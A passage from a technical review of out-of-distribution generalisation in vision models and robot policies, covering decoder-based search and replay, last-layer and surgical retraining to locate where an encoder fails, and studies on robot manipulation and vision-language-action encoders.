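In theory, the decoder's constraint should matter a great deal, but the decoder used in the experiments only approximates it. This decoder is a transformer in which each pixel draws information from the slots, with a penalty for drawing on more than one. Without the penalty, and with a more flexible architecture, accuracy on new backgrounds after replay was still 78.5%. The explicit constraint therefore accounts for at most about five percentage points of accuracy, and replay for around 70. Brady and colleagues suggest that the flexible decoder generalises through implicit biases, such as training dynamics.

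Dividing the code into slots may matter more. A convolutional VAE with a code of the same size but no slots had similar accuracy to the slot-based model on new backgrounds before search, but search improved the slot-based model much more. The two models also differ in architecture, so slots may not explain the whole difference.

The search minimises both the reconstruction error and the classifier's uncertainty. The uncertainty term pulls the code towards values the classifier was trained on, so some of the gain may come from this term rather than from inverting the decoder. Replay does not use the term, so its rise from 7.9% to 83.4% is clearer evidence of the decoder's contribution.

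*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) applies the consistency loss outside vision, in a tool that explains the predictions of time-series models, such as forecasts of energy demand. The tool represents a series by a small number of active concepts. Its faithfulness score measures how much the model's prediction changes when the tool removes the concepts it identifies as important. Training without the consistency loss lowered this score by 24%. Oublal and colleagues credit the loss with the tool's robustness to distribution shift, but measured this drop on a synthetic dataset rather than on their shifted ones. Their decoder also lets neighbouring concepts interact, which Wiedemer and colleagues' proof does not allow.

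### Scenes outside the theory

Search and replay both need a decoder that can draw the unseen scene. Montero and colleagues' decoder could not do this for squares on the right. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) reports that standard conditional diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, similarly struggle to combine concepts when the result lies outside the training distribution. The paper recommends models designed for composition, or special training after the main run.

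The theory's assumption about the generator helps explain some of these failures, such as the dots that Liang and colleagues' network failed to draw. If each coordinate of a dot had its own slot, no value of $n$ would make the generator fit the assumed form, because the coordinates interact through a product of bell curves, which is not a polynomial. Putting both coordinates in one slot avoids the problem, but then the theory no longer covers new combinations of them. Its guarantees therefore depend on dividing the scene so that factors with complicated interactions share a slot.

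Real scenes can break the assumptions in other ways. If one object completely hides another, many scenes produce the same image, and no method can recover the hidden object from that image alone. Brady and colleagues add that complex shadows and reflections may not fit their generator class. They did not test on ordinary photographs, whose factors are unknown.

### The cost of search, and when to use it

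On the PUG images, a search step took about 215 milliseconds for a batch of 32, and each batch needed up to 750 steps, or roughly five seconds per image. Replay took 15,000 training steps of about 170 milliseconds each, or under an hour in total, and adds no time per test image. Training with a decoder is also slower, at 366 milliseconds per step compared with 55 for a supervised encoder.

Kiruga, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Infer3D*, use search for the harder task of reconstructing a three-dimensional object from one photograph. Splatter Image, a network that does this in a single pass, works poorly when the camera is at an unusual angle. Infer3D instead generates a familiar-looking image from a code, gives that image to Splatter Image, and renders the resulting object from a candidate camera position. It then adjusts the code and the camera position until the rendering matches the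 photograph. To avoid settling on a poor solution, it starts with 600 candidates and drops the worst ones during the search.

For fire hydrants seen from unfamiliar camera positions, Infer3D achieved a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 18.5 decibels and Splatter Image 15.7, where higher means better image quality. For familiar positions, Splatter Image did better, scoring 21.5 to Infer3D's 20.6. Infer3D also used the true depth of the scene in this test, but without depth it still scored 17.5 on the unfamiliar views.

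Kiruga and colleagues use a renderer that follows the known geometry of cameras, so it can draw an object from angles it wasn't trained on. This lets their method handle new values of a factor, which the theory of Brady and colleagues does not cover. A decoder that learns everything from images lacks this advantage. The robot decoders of Dittadi and colleagues, for example, did not draw new hues, so a search could match a yellow cube only approximately. It might still recover the cube's rotation if an orange cube at the right angle gives the closest match.

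A full search with Infer3D takes about 2.8 minutes per image, so Kiruga and colleagues reserve it for unfamiliar inputs. Their program encodes and decodes each photograph once and starts a search only if the reconstruction error is high. When 10% of the images were unfamiliar, average time fell to 19 seconds. Average quality was 21.2, compared with 20.9 for Splatter Image alone and 20.3 for search on every image. They set the error threshold using five familiar and five unfamiliar objects, so the method needs a few examples of the expected shift.

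This check can also catch codes that are plausible but wrong. If an encoder gives a yellow cube the code of an orange one, the decoder draws an orange cube, which visibly differs from the input. In tests by Kiruga and colleagues, an unfamiliar image had a higher reconstruction error than a familiar one at least 96% of the time.

### The case for encoders without decoders

Many of the most successful vision models do not learn by reconstructing images. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) argue that reconstruction directs a model's capacity to the wrong features. Pixel error depends mostly on features that account for much of the variation between images, such as large areas of colour, while the features that identify an object may affect few pixels.

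To test this, they split images from TinyImageNet, a set of small labelled photographs, into components ordered by how much of the pixel variation each explains. A classifier given only the top components, which explain 90% of the variation, reached 45% accuracy, while one given only the bottom components, which explain about 20%, reached 55%. They also found that autoencoders learn the top components first. Among models with the same reconstruction error, accuracy on a ten-class task ranged from 50% to almost 90%.

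The problem was small for images without backgrounds and grew with more realistic images and finer distinctions between classes. Balestriero and LeCun prove that training the model to fill in hidden parts of an image can reduce the problem, but adding independent Gaussian noise does not.

Joint-embedding methods avoid reconstruction by training an encoder to give similar codes to two altered versions of the same image, such as different crops, while keeping the codes of different images apart. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, compare the two approaches mathematically, using linear models. They find that joint embedding works better when irrelevant features, such as a busy background, strongly affect the pixels. Reconstruction is preferable when these features are weak, because it depends less on choosing the right alterations. With either approach,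 more data cannot make up for alterations that don't match the irrelevant features.

Reconstruction can still work well at scale, so the weakness that Balestriero and LeCun describe is not an absolute limit on what it can learn. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) trained a model called Pixio to fill in hidden parts of two billion web images. Pixio performed comparably to or better than DINOv3, a leading model trained without pixel reconstruction.

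Also, their argument concerns which features an encoder learns from its training images, whereas Brady and colleagues' search and replay are meant to correct its codes for unseen combinations. On the PUG images, the VAE's features were good enough to identify 99.9% of familiar scenes, so missing features were not the main cause of its failure on new ones.

The criticism does apply to search that compares pixels, since a detail such as a cube's rotation barely affects the error. Kiruga and colleagues had a related problem when they trained on synthetic cars and tested on photographs of real ones, whose reflections and lighting made pixel comparisons useless. They instead compared features from DINOv2, an encoder trained without a decoder, and added a depth term. The mean error in the reconstructed shape was 0.131, against 0.219 for Splatter Image. But when they gave Splatter Image the same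 kind of features and estimated depth, its error fell to 0.152, so about three quarters of the improvement did not require search.

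## Retraining the predictor to find out which part failed

Search and replay both repair the encoder's codes, which helps only if the codes are wrong. When a system does badly on shifted data, an engineer can often find out whether the codes are wrong with a fairly easy experiment. The engineer keeps the encoder frozen, labels some of the shifted data, trains a new predictor on the codes, and compares its accuracy with the old predictor's.

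If accuracy returns to its former level, the codes still contain the information the task needs, and the old predictor was using it incorrectly. If accuracy hardly changes, either the encoder has lost the information or the codes contain it in a form that the new predictor cannot use. Results can also fall in between, as in the linear example with $w = 1$, where retraining removed half of the error.

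### A worked diagnosis

The accuracies in this example are invented. A system classifies objects in images from a familiar camera and then receives images from a new one.

| Invented accuracies | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Old predictor, familiar camera | 95% | 95% |
| Old predictor, new camera | 60% | 60% |
| New predictor, new camera | 92% | 65% |
| Share of the lost accuracy recovered | 91% | 14% |

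The last row divides the gain from retraining by the original loss, which for case A is $(92-60)/(95-60)$. In case A, the engineer can keep the encoder and replace the predictor. In case B, the encoder is the most likely cause of the failure, but the engineer should run several checks before replacing it.

The new predictor must be tested on images it was not trained on. If each code has 2,048 numbers and there are only 1,000 labelled images, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so we would learn nothing about the codes from its accuracy on those images.

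A constant-output baseline gives the accuracy of a predictor that ignores the image. If 58% of the new camera's images show the same class, always naming that class scores 58%, so the old predictor's 60% is hardly better. With ten equally common classes, the baseline is 10%, and a score of 60% means the codes still contain a lot of information about the object.

Predictors of several sizes are also worth trying. If, in case B, a linear classifier scores 65% and a network with two hidden layers scores 90%, the information survived in a form that a linear classifier cannot use. Larger predictors need more labels, so the engineer should check whether accuracy is still rising as the number of labelled images grows.

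Finally, 95% may be an unrealistic target. If the new camera blurs its images, perhaps no system could classify them that well. A better target is the accuracy of a new system, encoder included, trained on images from the new camera. If that system also scores only 66%, the images lack the information needed to classify them more accurately.

### A network with known damage

A network with a known fault helps us check whether the test can find it. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) created several such networks from one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network has three blocks of convolutional layers, which act as the encoder, and a final linear layer, which acts as the predictor. They added noise to the parameters of one part at a time, then retrained one part and froze the others.

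| Part retrained | Noise in first block | Noise in second block | Noise in third block | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |
| Third block | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| First block | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |

Retraining the last layer repaired damage to that layer but not to the encoder, so this test correctly identified the damaged part each time. Retraining the encoder is a less reliable test, because retraining its third block repaired a damaged last layer just as well as retraining the last layer did. An improvement after adapting the encoder therefore doesn't prove that the encoder was at fault.

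Lee and colleagues also prove that a new last layer sometimes cannot help, even when the shifted input has lost no information. Their network computes $v^\top \phi(Bx)$, where $B$ is the first layer, $\phi$ applies a ReLU to each number and $v$ is the last layer. Suppose $Bx$ has only positive entries in training, and the shift reverses the sign of every input. All entries of $Bx$ are then negative, so the ReLU turns every input into the same code of zeros, and the network gives the same output for every input whatever $v$ is. Replacing $B$ with $-B$ cancels the sign change and solves the problem completely.

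### Scenes with altered objects

If an object-centric encoder such as Slot Attention gives each object its own slot, as intended, an unfamiliar object should spoil only that slot. Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* and then retrained the predictors. They trained 250 models on five datasets of synthetic scenes. For each dataset, they trained four object-centric models (MONet, GENESIS, Slot Attention and SPACE) with ten random seeds each, and two kinds of VAE with five seeds each. Four datasets showed solid shapes on a floor (CLEVR), towers of blocks, Tetris pieces and flat coloured shapes. The fifth had no labels for object properties, so they used it only to test how well the models separate objects.

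The predictors trained on the codes of 10,000 images and estimated properties such as each object's shape, size and position. Because slots have no fixed order, an algorithm matched predictions to objects so as to minimise the total error. The encoders trained only on the original scenes. The test scenes had two kinds of alteration:

- In one kind, a single object changed. It received a random new colour or the texture of Hokusai's print *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, or a triangle appeared among flat shapes that had never included one.
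- In the other kind, the whole scene changed. A grey square covered part of it, the image was a magnified view of the scene's centre, or a CLEVR scene contained more than the six objects that were the maximum in training.

When one object was altered, the old predictors stayed accurate on the other objects but were often much worse on the altered one, even though the score excluded properties that the alteration had made meaningless, such as the colour of a recoloured object. The harm therefore spread to other properties in the same slot but not to other slots. By contrast, in the single-object images of Schott and colleagues, predictions of the unshifted factors usually stayed almost as accurate as before. The object-centric models could generally still separate the objects, though a new texture sometimes made the separation moderately worse.

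When the whole scene changed, accuracy fell about as much as it had for single altered objects. Retraining the predictors then improved accuracy slightly, but not to its original level. For single altered objects, retraining did not clearly help. Both results held for four sizes of predictor, from a linear model to a network with three hidden layers. Dittadi and colleagues attribute them to OOD2, since a new predictor cannot correct inaccurate codes.

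A detail in the paper's appendix weakens the evidence from scenes with one altered object. When the team retrained the predictors on these scenes, they used only the unaltered objects, to keep inaccurate codes from distorting the training. The new predictors therefore had no labelled examples of altered objects. They learned almost the same task as the old ones, so we would expect little improvement whether or not the altered object's code was accurate. A proper test would train on some altered objects and test on others.

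The whole-scene experiments avoid this problem because the new predictors trained on objects from the altered scenes. But two of the alterations remove part of the picture, so some information was missing before the image reached the encoder. The grey square covers 16% of the image, although the team placed it where it hid relatively little of the objects. The magnified view keeps only about 44% of the original area. Encoders trained on such scenes would have been a fair comparison. The partial recovery is consistent with the OOD2 explanation, but without that comparison it does not show how much of the loss came from the encoder.

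The VAEs followed a similar trend, but their accuracy was often too close to the constant-output baseline to support a conclusion. This baseline can be surprisingly high when an algorithm pairs each prediction with the object it fits best. For example, a predictor that always guesses one cube, one sphere and one cylinder will often be right about several objects.

The VAEs also show why predictor size matters. On the original Tetris scenes, a linear predictor was no better than the baseline at identifying the pieces from VAE codes, but a network with one or two hidden layers was fairly accurate. With only a linear predictor, the team would have wrongly concluded that the codes had lost the shape information.

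### When the information survives in a different place

In case A, the new predictor is accurate on the new camera but may be useless on the old one. The encoder might have kept the information about each object but arranged the codes for the two cameras so differently that no single predictor could work for both. If so, it seems wrong to attribute the failure to the old predictor.

Galstyan and colleagues distinguish these possibilities by training two extra classifiers on the frozen codes. One trains on labelled data from the new domain, and the other on labelled data from the old and new domains together. Four error rates then matter:

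- $e_0'$ is the original classifier's error on the training domains.
- $e_1'$ is the error on the new domain of the classifier trained there.
- $e_2'$ is the error on the new domain of the classifier trained on both.
- $e_3'$ is the original classifier's error on the new domain.

They split the last of these into

$$e_3' = e_0' + (e_1' - e_0') + (e_2' - e_1') + (e_3' - e_2').$$

The difference $e_1' - e_0'$ measures how much harder it is to separate the classes in the new domain's codes, and a large value suggests that the encoder has lost information. The difference $e_2' - e_1'$ measures misalignment, the extra error from requiring one classifier to serve both domains. This difference is closely related to $\lambda$ in the domain-adaptation bound. The remaining difference, $e_3' - e_2'$, is error that a better choice of classifier would have avoided.

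In the same invented example, suppose the classifier trained on data from both cameras scores 91% on the new camera in case A. The table also shows a version of case A where it scores only 70%, and case B, where it scores 64%.

| Invented errors, in percentage points | Case A, 91% | Case A, 70% | Case B, 64% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on familiar data | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Classes harder to separate | 3 | 3 | 30 |
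| Misalignment | 1 | 22 | 1 |
| Poor choice of classifier | 31 | 10 | 4 |
| Total error on the new camera | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Retraining the predictor gives 92% in both versions of case A, but only in the first was the old predictor mainly to blame.

Galstyan and colleagues applied this method to coloured digits and hospital slides. In their version of Colored MNIST, each digit has its own colour within a domain, and the colours change between domains. Most methods had an error above 80% on an unseen domain, but a classifier trained on the encoder's codes for that domain made almost no mistakes. The error came from misalignment and a poor choice of classifier. The colours were new to the encoder, so this is a case of OOD2 in which retraining the predictor works.

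However, the retrained classifier may have succeeded by using colour and ignoring the digit's shape, since colour alone identifies the digit within a single domain. Retraining shows that the codes contain something that predicts the label on the new data, but this may not be the property the engineer cares about. A method that penalises information about the domain in the codes did better without any labels from the new domain. With a strong enough penalty, its error on the unseen domain fell to 9%, the same as on the training domains.

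The hospital slides come from Camelyon17, where the task is to decide whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour. Here the better models lost most of their accuracy because the classes were harder to separate in the codes from an unseen hospital, which points to the encoder. The team then replaced the encoder with a frozen network trained without labels on ordinary photographs, and trained only a linear classifier on slides from the original hospitals. Error on the test hospital fell from 28.7% to 7.7%, and to 7.0% without weight decay.

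The replacement encoder had trained on no tissue, so the inputs were much further from its training data than from the original encoder's, but its codes were still more useful. The two encoders also have different architectures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data. It does show that a linear classifier trained on the old hospitals can work well on a new one if the codes are good.

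The same experiment showed a weakness of the retraining test. To estimate the lowest error a linear classifier could achieve on the frozen codes, the team trained one with labels from the unseen hospital included. The estimate for the test hospital was 6.2%, just below the errors achieved in practice. For another unseen hospital it was 12.3%, but a classifier trained without that hospital's labels reached 9.7%, so the retrained classifier had not found the best solution. A poor result after retraining can therefore come from how the new predictor was trained, even when nothing is wrong with the codes.

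### Repairing a reliance on misleading cues

The most successful examples of retraining involve spurious cues, features that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to it. In Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, 95% of the waterbird training images have water in the background, and 95% of the landbird images have land. A network that relies on the background does badly on the exceptions. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and cue the model classifies worst.

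In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson trained networks in the ordinary way, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group.

| Task | Misleading cue | Worst-group accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
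| CelebA: blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI: whether two sentences contradict each other | Words such as "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments: toxic or neutral comment | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

These results were as good as or close to those of methods that retrain the whole network. But average accuracy was lower on most of the tasks, such as 94.2% instead of 98.1% on Waterbirds, because the misleading cue helps on most images.

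This need not contradict the object-centric study, because most of these test images are familiar to the encoder. The smallest group in Waterbirds has only 56 training images, but the encoder trained on plenty of birds and backgrounds of each kind. This is closer to OOD1, where we expect retraining to work.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tried harder versions with the exceptions removed from training. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. It rose to 94% without retraining when they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, so the network had learned to recognise the birds. But it was pretrained on ImageNet and may have already learned about birds there.

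A further experiment avoided this advantage by training networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, which matched the class perfectly in training, and the bottom half showed something harder to recognise. On test images with mismatched halves, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer made it high when the bottom half was another digit or a piece of clothing, but helped much less when it was a photograph of a car or truck. Encoders can keep information that the predictor ignores, even for combinations absent from training, but they may fail to learn a difficult feature when a much easier one is enough.

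Gains were smaller when the images changed in style or quality. The team retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on a mixture of ordinary photographs and copies with altered textures. Accuracy rose from 23.8% to 27.2% on drawings and other artistic versions of objects, and from 39.8% to 40.7% on corrupted photographs. Training the whole network on the same mixture gave 27.6% and 45.7%, so most of the improvement on corrupted photographs required changes to the encoder. The retraining used no labels from either test set, so these results don't measure how much accuracy a last layer trained directly on corrupted photographs would recover.

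Even when the problem is misleading cues, retraining the last layer may only partly fix it. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to images of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the data have a coloured patch next to them, and none of the malignant ones do. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%. But accuracy fell from 94.3% to 77.7% on benign lesions without a patch, and from 90.1% to 87.4% on average.

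To find out why, Le and colleagues mapped which parts of an image activated each unit in the code. Some units responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch. Others responded to the lesion until a patch appeared, and then to the patch instead. The last layer can change how much weight it gives such a unit but cannot make the unit respond to the lesion alone. A mixture is harmless if the last layer can use other units to undo it, as when one unit outputs $x_1 + x_2$ and another outputs $x_2$. A unit that switches between lesion and patch is harder to correct this way. The evidence is tentative because activation maps can be inaccurate, as the paper acknowledges, and only 240 images were available for retraining.

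### Earlier layers may still have good codes

An encoder has many layers, and an early one may handle a shift that a later one does not. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, froze networks and trained a separate linear classifier on the output of each layer. They compared the best earlier layer with the layer that last-layer retraining normally uses, the one just before the network's own classifier.

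With plenty of labelled shifted data, classifiers trained on the best earlier layer of a residual network were more accurate than those trained on the last layer, by 16.8 percentage points on coloured digits and 6.3 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Worst-group accuracy was also 6.3 points higher on MultiCelebA, a set of faces with several misleading cues. The advantage remained with nonlinear classifiers and after controlling for the length of the codes. In vision transformers the difference was small, from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 1.3.

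An engineer in case B should therefore try attaching the new predictor to an earlier layer before giving up on the encoder. The final layers may have discarded information that earlier layers still contain. The shortage of labels makes this more useful, as the advantage on MultiCelebA grew to 27 points with at most 3% of the shifted labels.

Earlier layers also helped when the new classifiers trained only on the original data:

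| Worst-group accuracy | Layer before the classifier | Best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% |

Uselis and Oh still needed labelled shifted data to choose the best layer. They also found that retraining the last layer on the original data alone improved worst-group accuracy on all three datasets. This suggests another control for the retraining test, which is to train a second new predictor on the original data and measure how much of the improvement comes from retraining itself and how much from the new labels.

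They attribute this to later layers specialising too closely in the training data. For each group of images, they compared the average distance between training and test codes with the average distance among the training codes. In rare groups, such as blond men in CelebA, test codes were furthest from the training codes in the layer just before the classifier. On Waterbirds, however, the choice of layer made almost no difference once shifted labels were available. Scores for the last two layers before the classifier were 94.0% and 93.9%, so retraining the last layer was already enough.

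### Choosing which layers to adapt

If a new predictor does not help at any layer, the remaining option is to change the encoder. Lee and colleagues compared fine-tuning a whole network on a small amount of shifted data with surgical fine-tuning, their term for fine-tuning one block of layers and freezing the rest. The best block to tune depended on the type of shift.

| Shift | No adaptation | Whole network | Best single part | Which part |
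|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | First block |
| New subtypes of familiar classes (Entity-30) | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | A middle block |
| Misleading cue (CelebA, worst group) | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% | Last layer |
| Reassigned labels on unchanged CIFAR-10 images | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | Last layer |

The last row is a useful check because the images are the same as before, so any errors must come from the predictor. Corruption changes fine details that early layers process, which would explain why adapting the first block is enough. Fine-tuning everything did slightly worse, probably because the other layers can overfit a small dataset and forget what they learned earlier.

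On Camelyon17, a large pretrained vision transformer had 86.2% accuracy at a new hospital without adaptation. With 100 labelled patches from that hospital, accuracy rose to 90.1% with a new last layer and 95.6% after tuning only the first layer, which turns patches of pixels into vectors. Hospitals differ in lighting, so a fault in the early layers is plausible. On satellite images from a new region, tuning the last three blocks worked best, raising accuracy from 35.5% to 44.9%, compared with 36.9% for a new last layer.

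However, the diagnosis can change with the training method. When the team switched to the AdamW optimiser for both the original training and the adaptation, the Camelyon17 model scored 96.2% on the new hospital before any adaptation. Tuning the first layer raised this to 96.9%, and tuning the last layer instead raised it to 96.7%. Better training could have avoided most of the damage that had seemed to come from the shift.

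Trying every block takes one training run per block, so Lee and colleagues tested a shortcut. For each layer, it divides the size of the loss gradient on the shifted data by the size of the layer's parameters, then trains layers with a high ratio faster. In the networks with known damage, this ratio was consistently higher in the damaged part, so it can help locate a fault in a single run. On real shifts, the shortcut matched or beat fine-tuning the whole network but was usually less accurate than training only the best block. On the reassigned labels, it reached 87.7% accuracy, compared with 93.8% for the best block.

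## Evidence from reinforcement-learning agents and real robots

The tests so far score each image separately. When the predictor is a robot's policy, its output moves the arm and so changes the next image. An error in one code can then cause further errors, or a later movement can correct it. Träuble and colleagues studied this by training 11,520 policies for the simulated robot finger on 240 frozen encoders. They then tested the policies after changing the cube's colour, replacing the cube with a sphere, or moving to the physical robot.

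### Reaching and pushing a cube

The encoders were VAEs like those of Dittadi and colleagues, with codes of ten numbers. Half were trained with weak supervision and half without, and half of each group were trained with input noise. Each policy receives the code and sensor readings of the joint angles and velocities, and outputs a movement for the three joints. In the reaching task, the fingertip has two seconds to get to a fixed cube. In the pushing task, it has four seconds to move the cube to a goal position, which is also an input to the policy.

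The policies learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. For reaching, the reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = 750\,(d_{t-1} - d_t),$$

where $d_t$ is the distance from the fingertip to the cube. When we add up the rewards of an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate distances cancel and leave $750\,(d_0 - d_T)$. The total depends only on how much closer the fingertip ends up, and not on the cube's colour or rotation.

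The team trained 20 reaching policies on every encoder. Pushing takes about ten times as much computation, so they trained ten pushing policies on each of 96 encoders. They then repeated both sets of training runs with a penalty on the weights in the policy's first layer. Almost all the policies learned their task, and the reaching policies were nearly perfect.

Each policy was trained on four of the eight colours the encoder was trained on, then tested on the other four (OOD1) and on colours new to the encoder (OOD2). The number of training colours is therefore the same for both tests, unlike in the image study.

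### Choosing an encoder before training the policy

Policies with higher training reward tended to do better under OOD1, but training reward did not predict reward under OOD2. How well the encoder's VAE reconstructed familiar images showed the same pattern. In the reaching task, its rank correlation with reward was about 0.4 under OOD1 and close to zero under OOD2, as expected from the theory of underdetermined encoders.

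The transfer score, which is the error of a simple factor predictor on shifted images, predicted reward much better. For colours new to the encoder, agents whose encoders had lower errors earned higher rewards, with an absolute rank correlation of at least 0.8. The score on real photographs also predicted reward for new simulated colours (0.6 to 0.7), so the shift used to compute the score need not exactly match the one the agent faces. A transfer score computed under OOD1 also predicted OOD1 reward, though less strongly. Errors in predicting the cube's position and rotation accounted for most of the correlation with reward.

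An engineer can use this score to choose an encoder without training a reaching policy for each candidate, which would take about a thousand times as much computation as training the factor predictor. But the score requires some labelled images from the new conditions.

Disentanglement was only weakly associated with OOD1 reward and not associated with OOD2 reward. As in the image study, disentangled codes also tended to be more informative about the factors. To separate the effect of disentanglement from that of informativeness, Träuble and colleagues predicted each policy's success from the five cases with the most similar factor accuracy and subtracted this prediction from the actual result. The remaining differences in success on the reaching task were not associated with disentanglement.

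The penalty on first-layer weights was meant to encourage the policy to ignore irrelevant dimensions, since an ordinary network might otherwise have no particular reason to exploit a disentangled code. The penalty improved results under both kinds of shift, but disentangled encoders did not benefit more than others. Input noise during encoder training again helped under OOD2.

### The sphere and the real robot

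Every test with a sphere counts as OOD2, even when the sphere's colour is familiar. The table gives the share of reaching policies that ended with the fingertip within 5 cm of the object on average.

| Test | Policies | Within 5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated sphere, colours from policy training | 960 | All |
| Simulated sphere, colours new to the policy only | 960 | Over 98.5% |
| Simulated sphere, colours new to the encoder | 960 | Almost 70% |
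| Real cube, green or blue | 50, selected | About 80% |

Five centimetres is a fairly generous limit. Cube positions in the image dataset span 22 cm. If objects were spread evenly over a square of that width, a finger that always went to the middle would miss by about 8.4 cm on average. The policies must therefore be using the images, but they can meet the limit without locating the object precisely.

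The real-robot result also depends on how the team chose the policies. They first ran 960 policies on the physical robot, without further training, using a red cube in two positions. Many did well, and the best predictors of success included the transfer score on real photographs. The team then picked 50 policies whose encoders had low errors on those photographs and tested them with green and blue cubes in four positions. An engineer who can use labelled real images to choose an encoder might therefore achieve the 80%, but an unselected policy would probably do worse.

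For pushing, Träuble and colleagues again chose policies with good transfer scores. They show several successful episodes on the real robot but do not report a success rate.

### Why reaching can succeed with a wrong code

Reaching for an object requires its position, but not its colour or shape. If the encoder gets the colour or shape wrong, for example by encoding a sphere as a cube, the movement is still correct as long as the encoded position is right. An error in rotation may not matter much either.

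A policy can succeed at reaching even when the code has a moderate error in the cube's position. Suppose the code places the cube 3 cm too far to the left in every image. The joint sensors let the policy correct inaccurate arm movements, but they contain no information about the cube, so the fingertip stops about 3 cm from its target. The attempt still counts as a success because the fingertip is within 5 cm. In the pushing task, the same error could make the finger miss the cube or turn it instead of moving it forward. Success at reaching therefore does not show that the code is accurate enough for harder tasks.

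### Recovering from errors

*Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?* (Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen, 2025) compares three frozen encoders on harder tasks. R3M was trained on videos of people handling objects, and DINO on ordinary images. SAVi, which gives each object its own slot, was trained on recordings of the robot tasks themselves. For each task, a policy learned to imitate 2,000 demonstrations in a simulator, using a single camera and no joint sensors. The table gives success rates over 300 attempts.

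| Task and encoder | Familiar conditions | New colours of other objects | New backgrounds | New sizes of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cube, R3M | 88% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Push a cube, SAVi | 69% | 55% | 60% | 56% |
| Pick up a cube, R3M | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pick up a cube, SAVi | 56% | 44% | 48% | 51% |

The policies based on DINO never succeeded, even in familiar conditions. No policy succeeded at a third task, placing the cube in a bin. Policies based on R3M usually grasped the cube in the picking task but then released it in the wrong place.

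The new colours were outside SAVi's training data, so its result is a clear case of OOD2. R3M's training videos probably included objects of many colours, yet its policy lost far more accuracy than SAVi's. Separate slots may have helped the SAVi policy ignore the other objects. But the encoders also differ in size and training data, and Chapin and colleagues did not retrain the policies on the new scenes, so we cannot tell how much of R3M's loss came from its codes.

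Their recordings also show a difference that single-image accuracy does not measure. When a push failed, the R3M policy could often recover and try again, while the SAVi policy tended to get stuck. Recovery matters a great deal in long tasks. A policy that makes 50 decisions, each with a 5% chance of a fatal error, succeeds in only $0.95^{50} \approx 8\%$ of attempts. If it can undo most of its errors, the same error rate may do little harm.

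### When robot training changes the encoder

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models (VLAs). To build one, developers start with a vision-language model, which combines a visual encoder with a language model and is trained on images and text from the web. They then train it on robot demonstrations to turn images and instructions into movements. This second stage often updates the encoder, which may then lose abilities it learned from the more varied web images.

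In *ReVLA*, Dey, Zaech and colleagues (2024) looked for such damage in OpenVLA, a model trained on about 970,000 robot demonstrations. OpenVLA has two visual encoders, DINOv2 for spatial detail and SigLIP for features related to language. They froze the original DINOv2 and OpenVLA's version of it, and trained new predictors to estimate depth from each one's output. The depth maps from the original were good. With OpenVLA's version, a large predictor gave a constant output and a linear one produced maps without detail. This is direct evidence that OpenVLA's DINOv2 had lost spatial information, or at least no longer kept it in a form these predictors could use.

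They then restored the original encoders while training the rest of the model on 73,500 robot recordings. One version restored them at once. The other mixed the two sets of weights,

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{OpenVLA}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}},$$

and raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps, giving the policy time to adjust. As a control, another copy of OpenVLA trained on the same recordings without restored encoders. The unfamiliar objects were a pear, a mustard bottle and a tomato can, alone or among other items, in 216 simulated attempts per model.

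| Model | Familiar can, lifted | Unfamiliar object, grasped | Unfamiliar object, lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 17.7% | 34.8% | 16.2% |
| OpenVLA, extra training | 36.1% | 31.7% | 13.5% |
| Encoders restored at once | 54.4% | 49.5% | 28.7% |
| Encoders restored gradually | 60.0% | 57.9% | 27.8% |

Restoring the encoders roughly doubled the success rate on unfamiliar objects compared with the control. But it also helped a lot with the familiar can, so the original encoders were better for this robot in general. About half of the grasps in the last row did not lead to a successful lift. Dey and colleagues suggest that the arm lacked precise control at that stage, which better vision alone might not fix.

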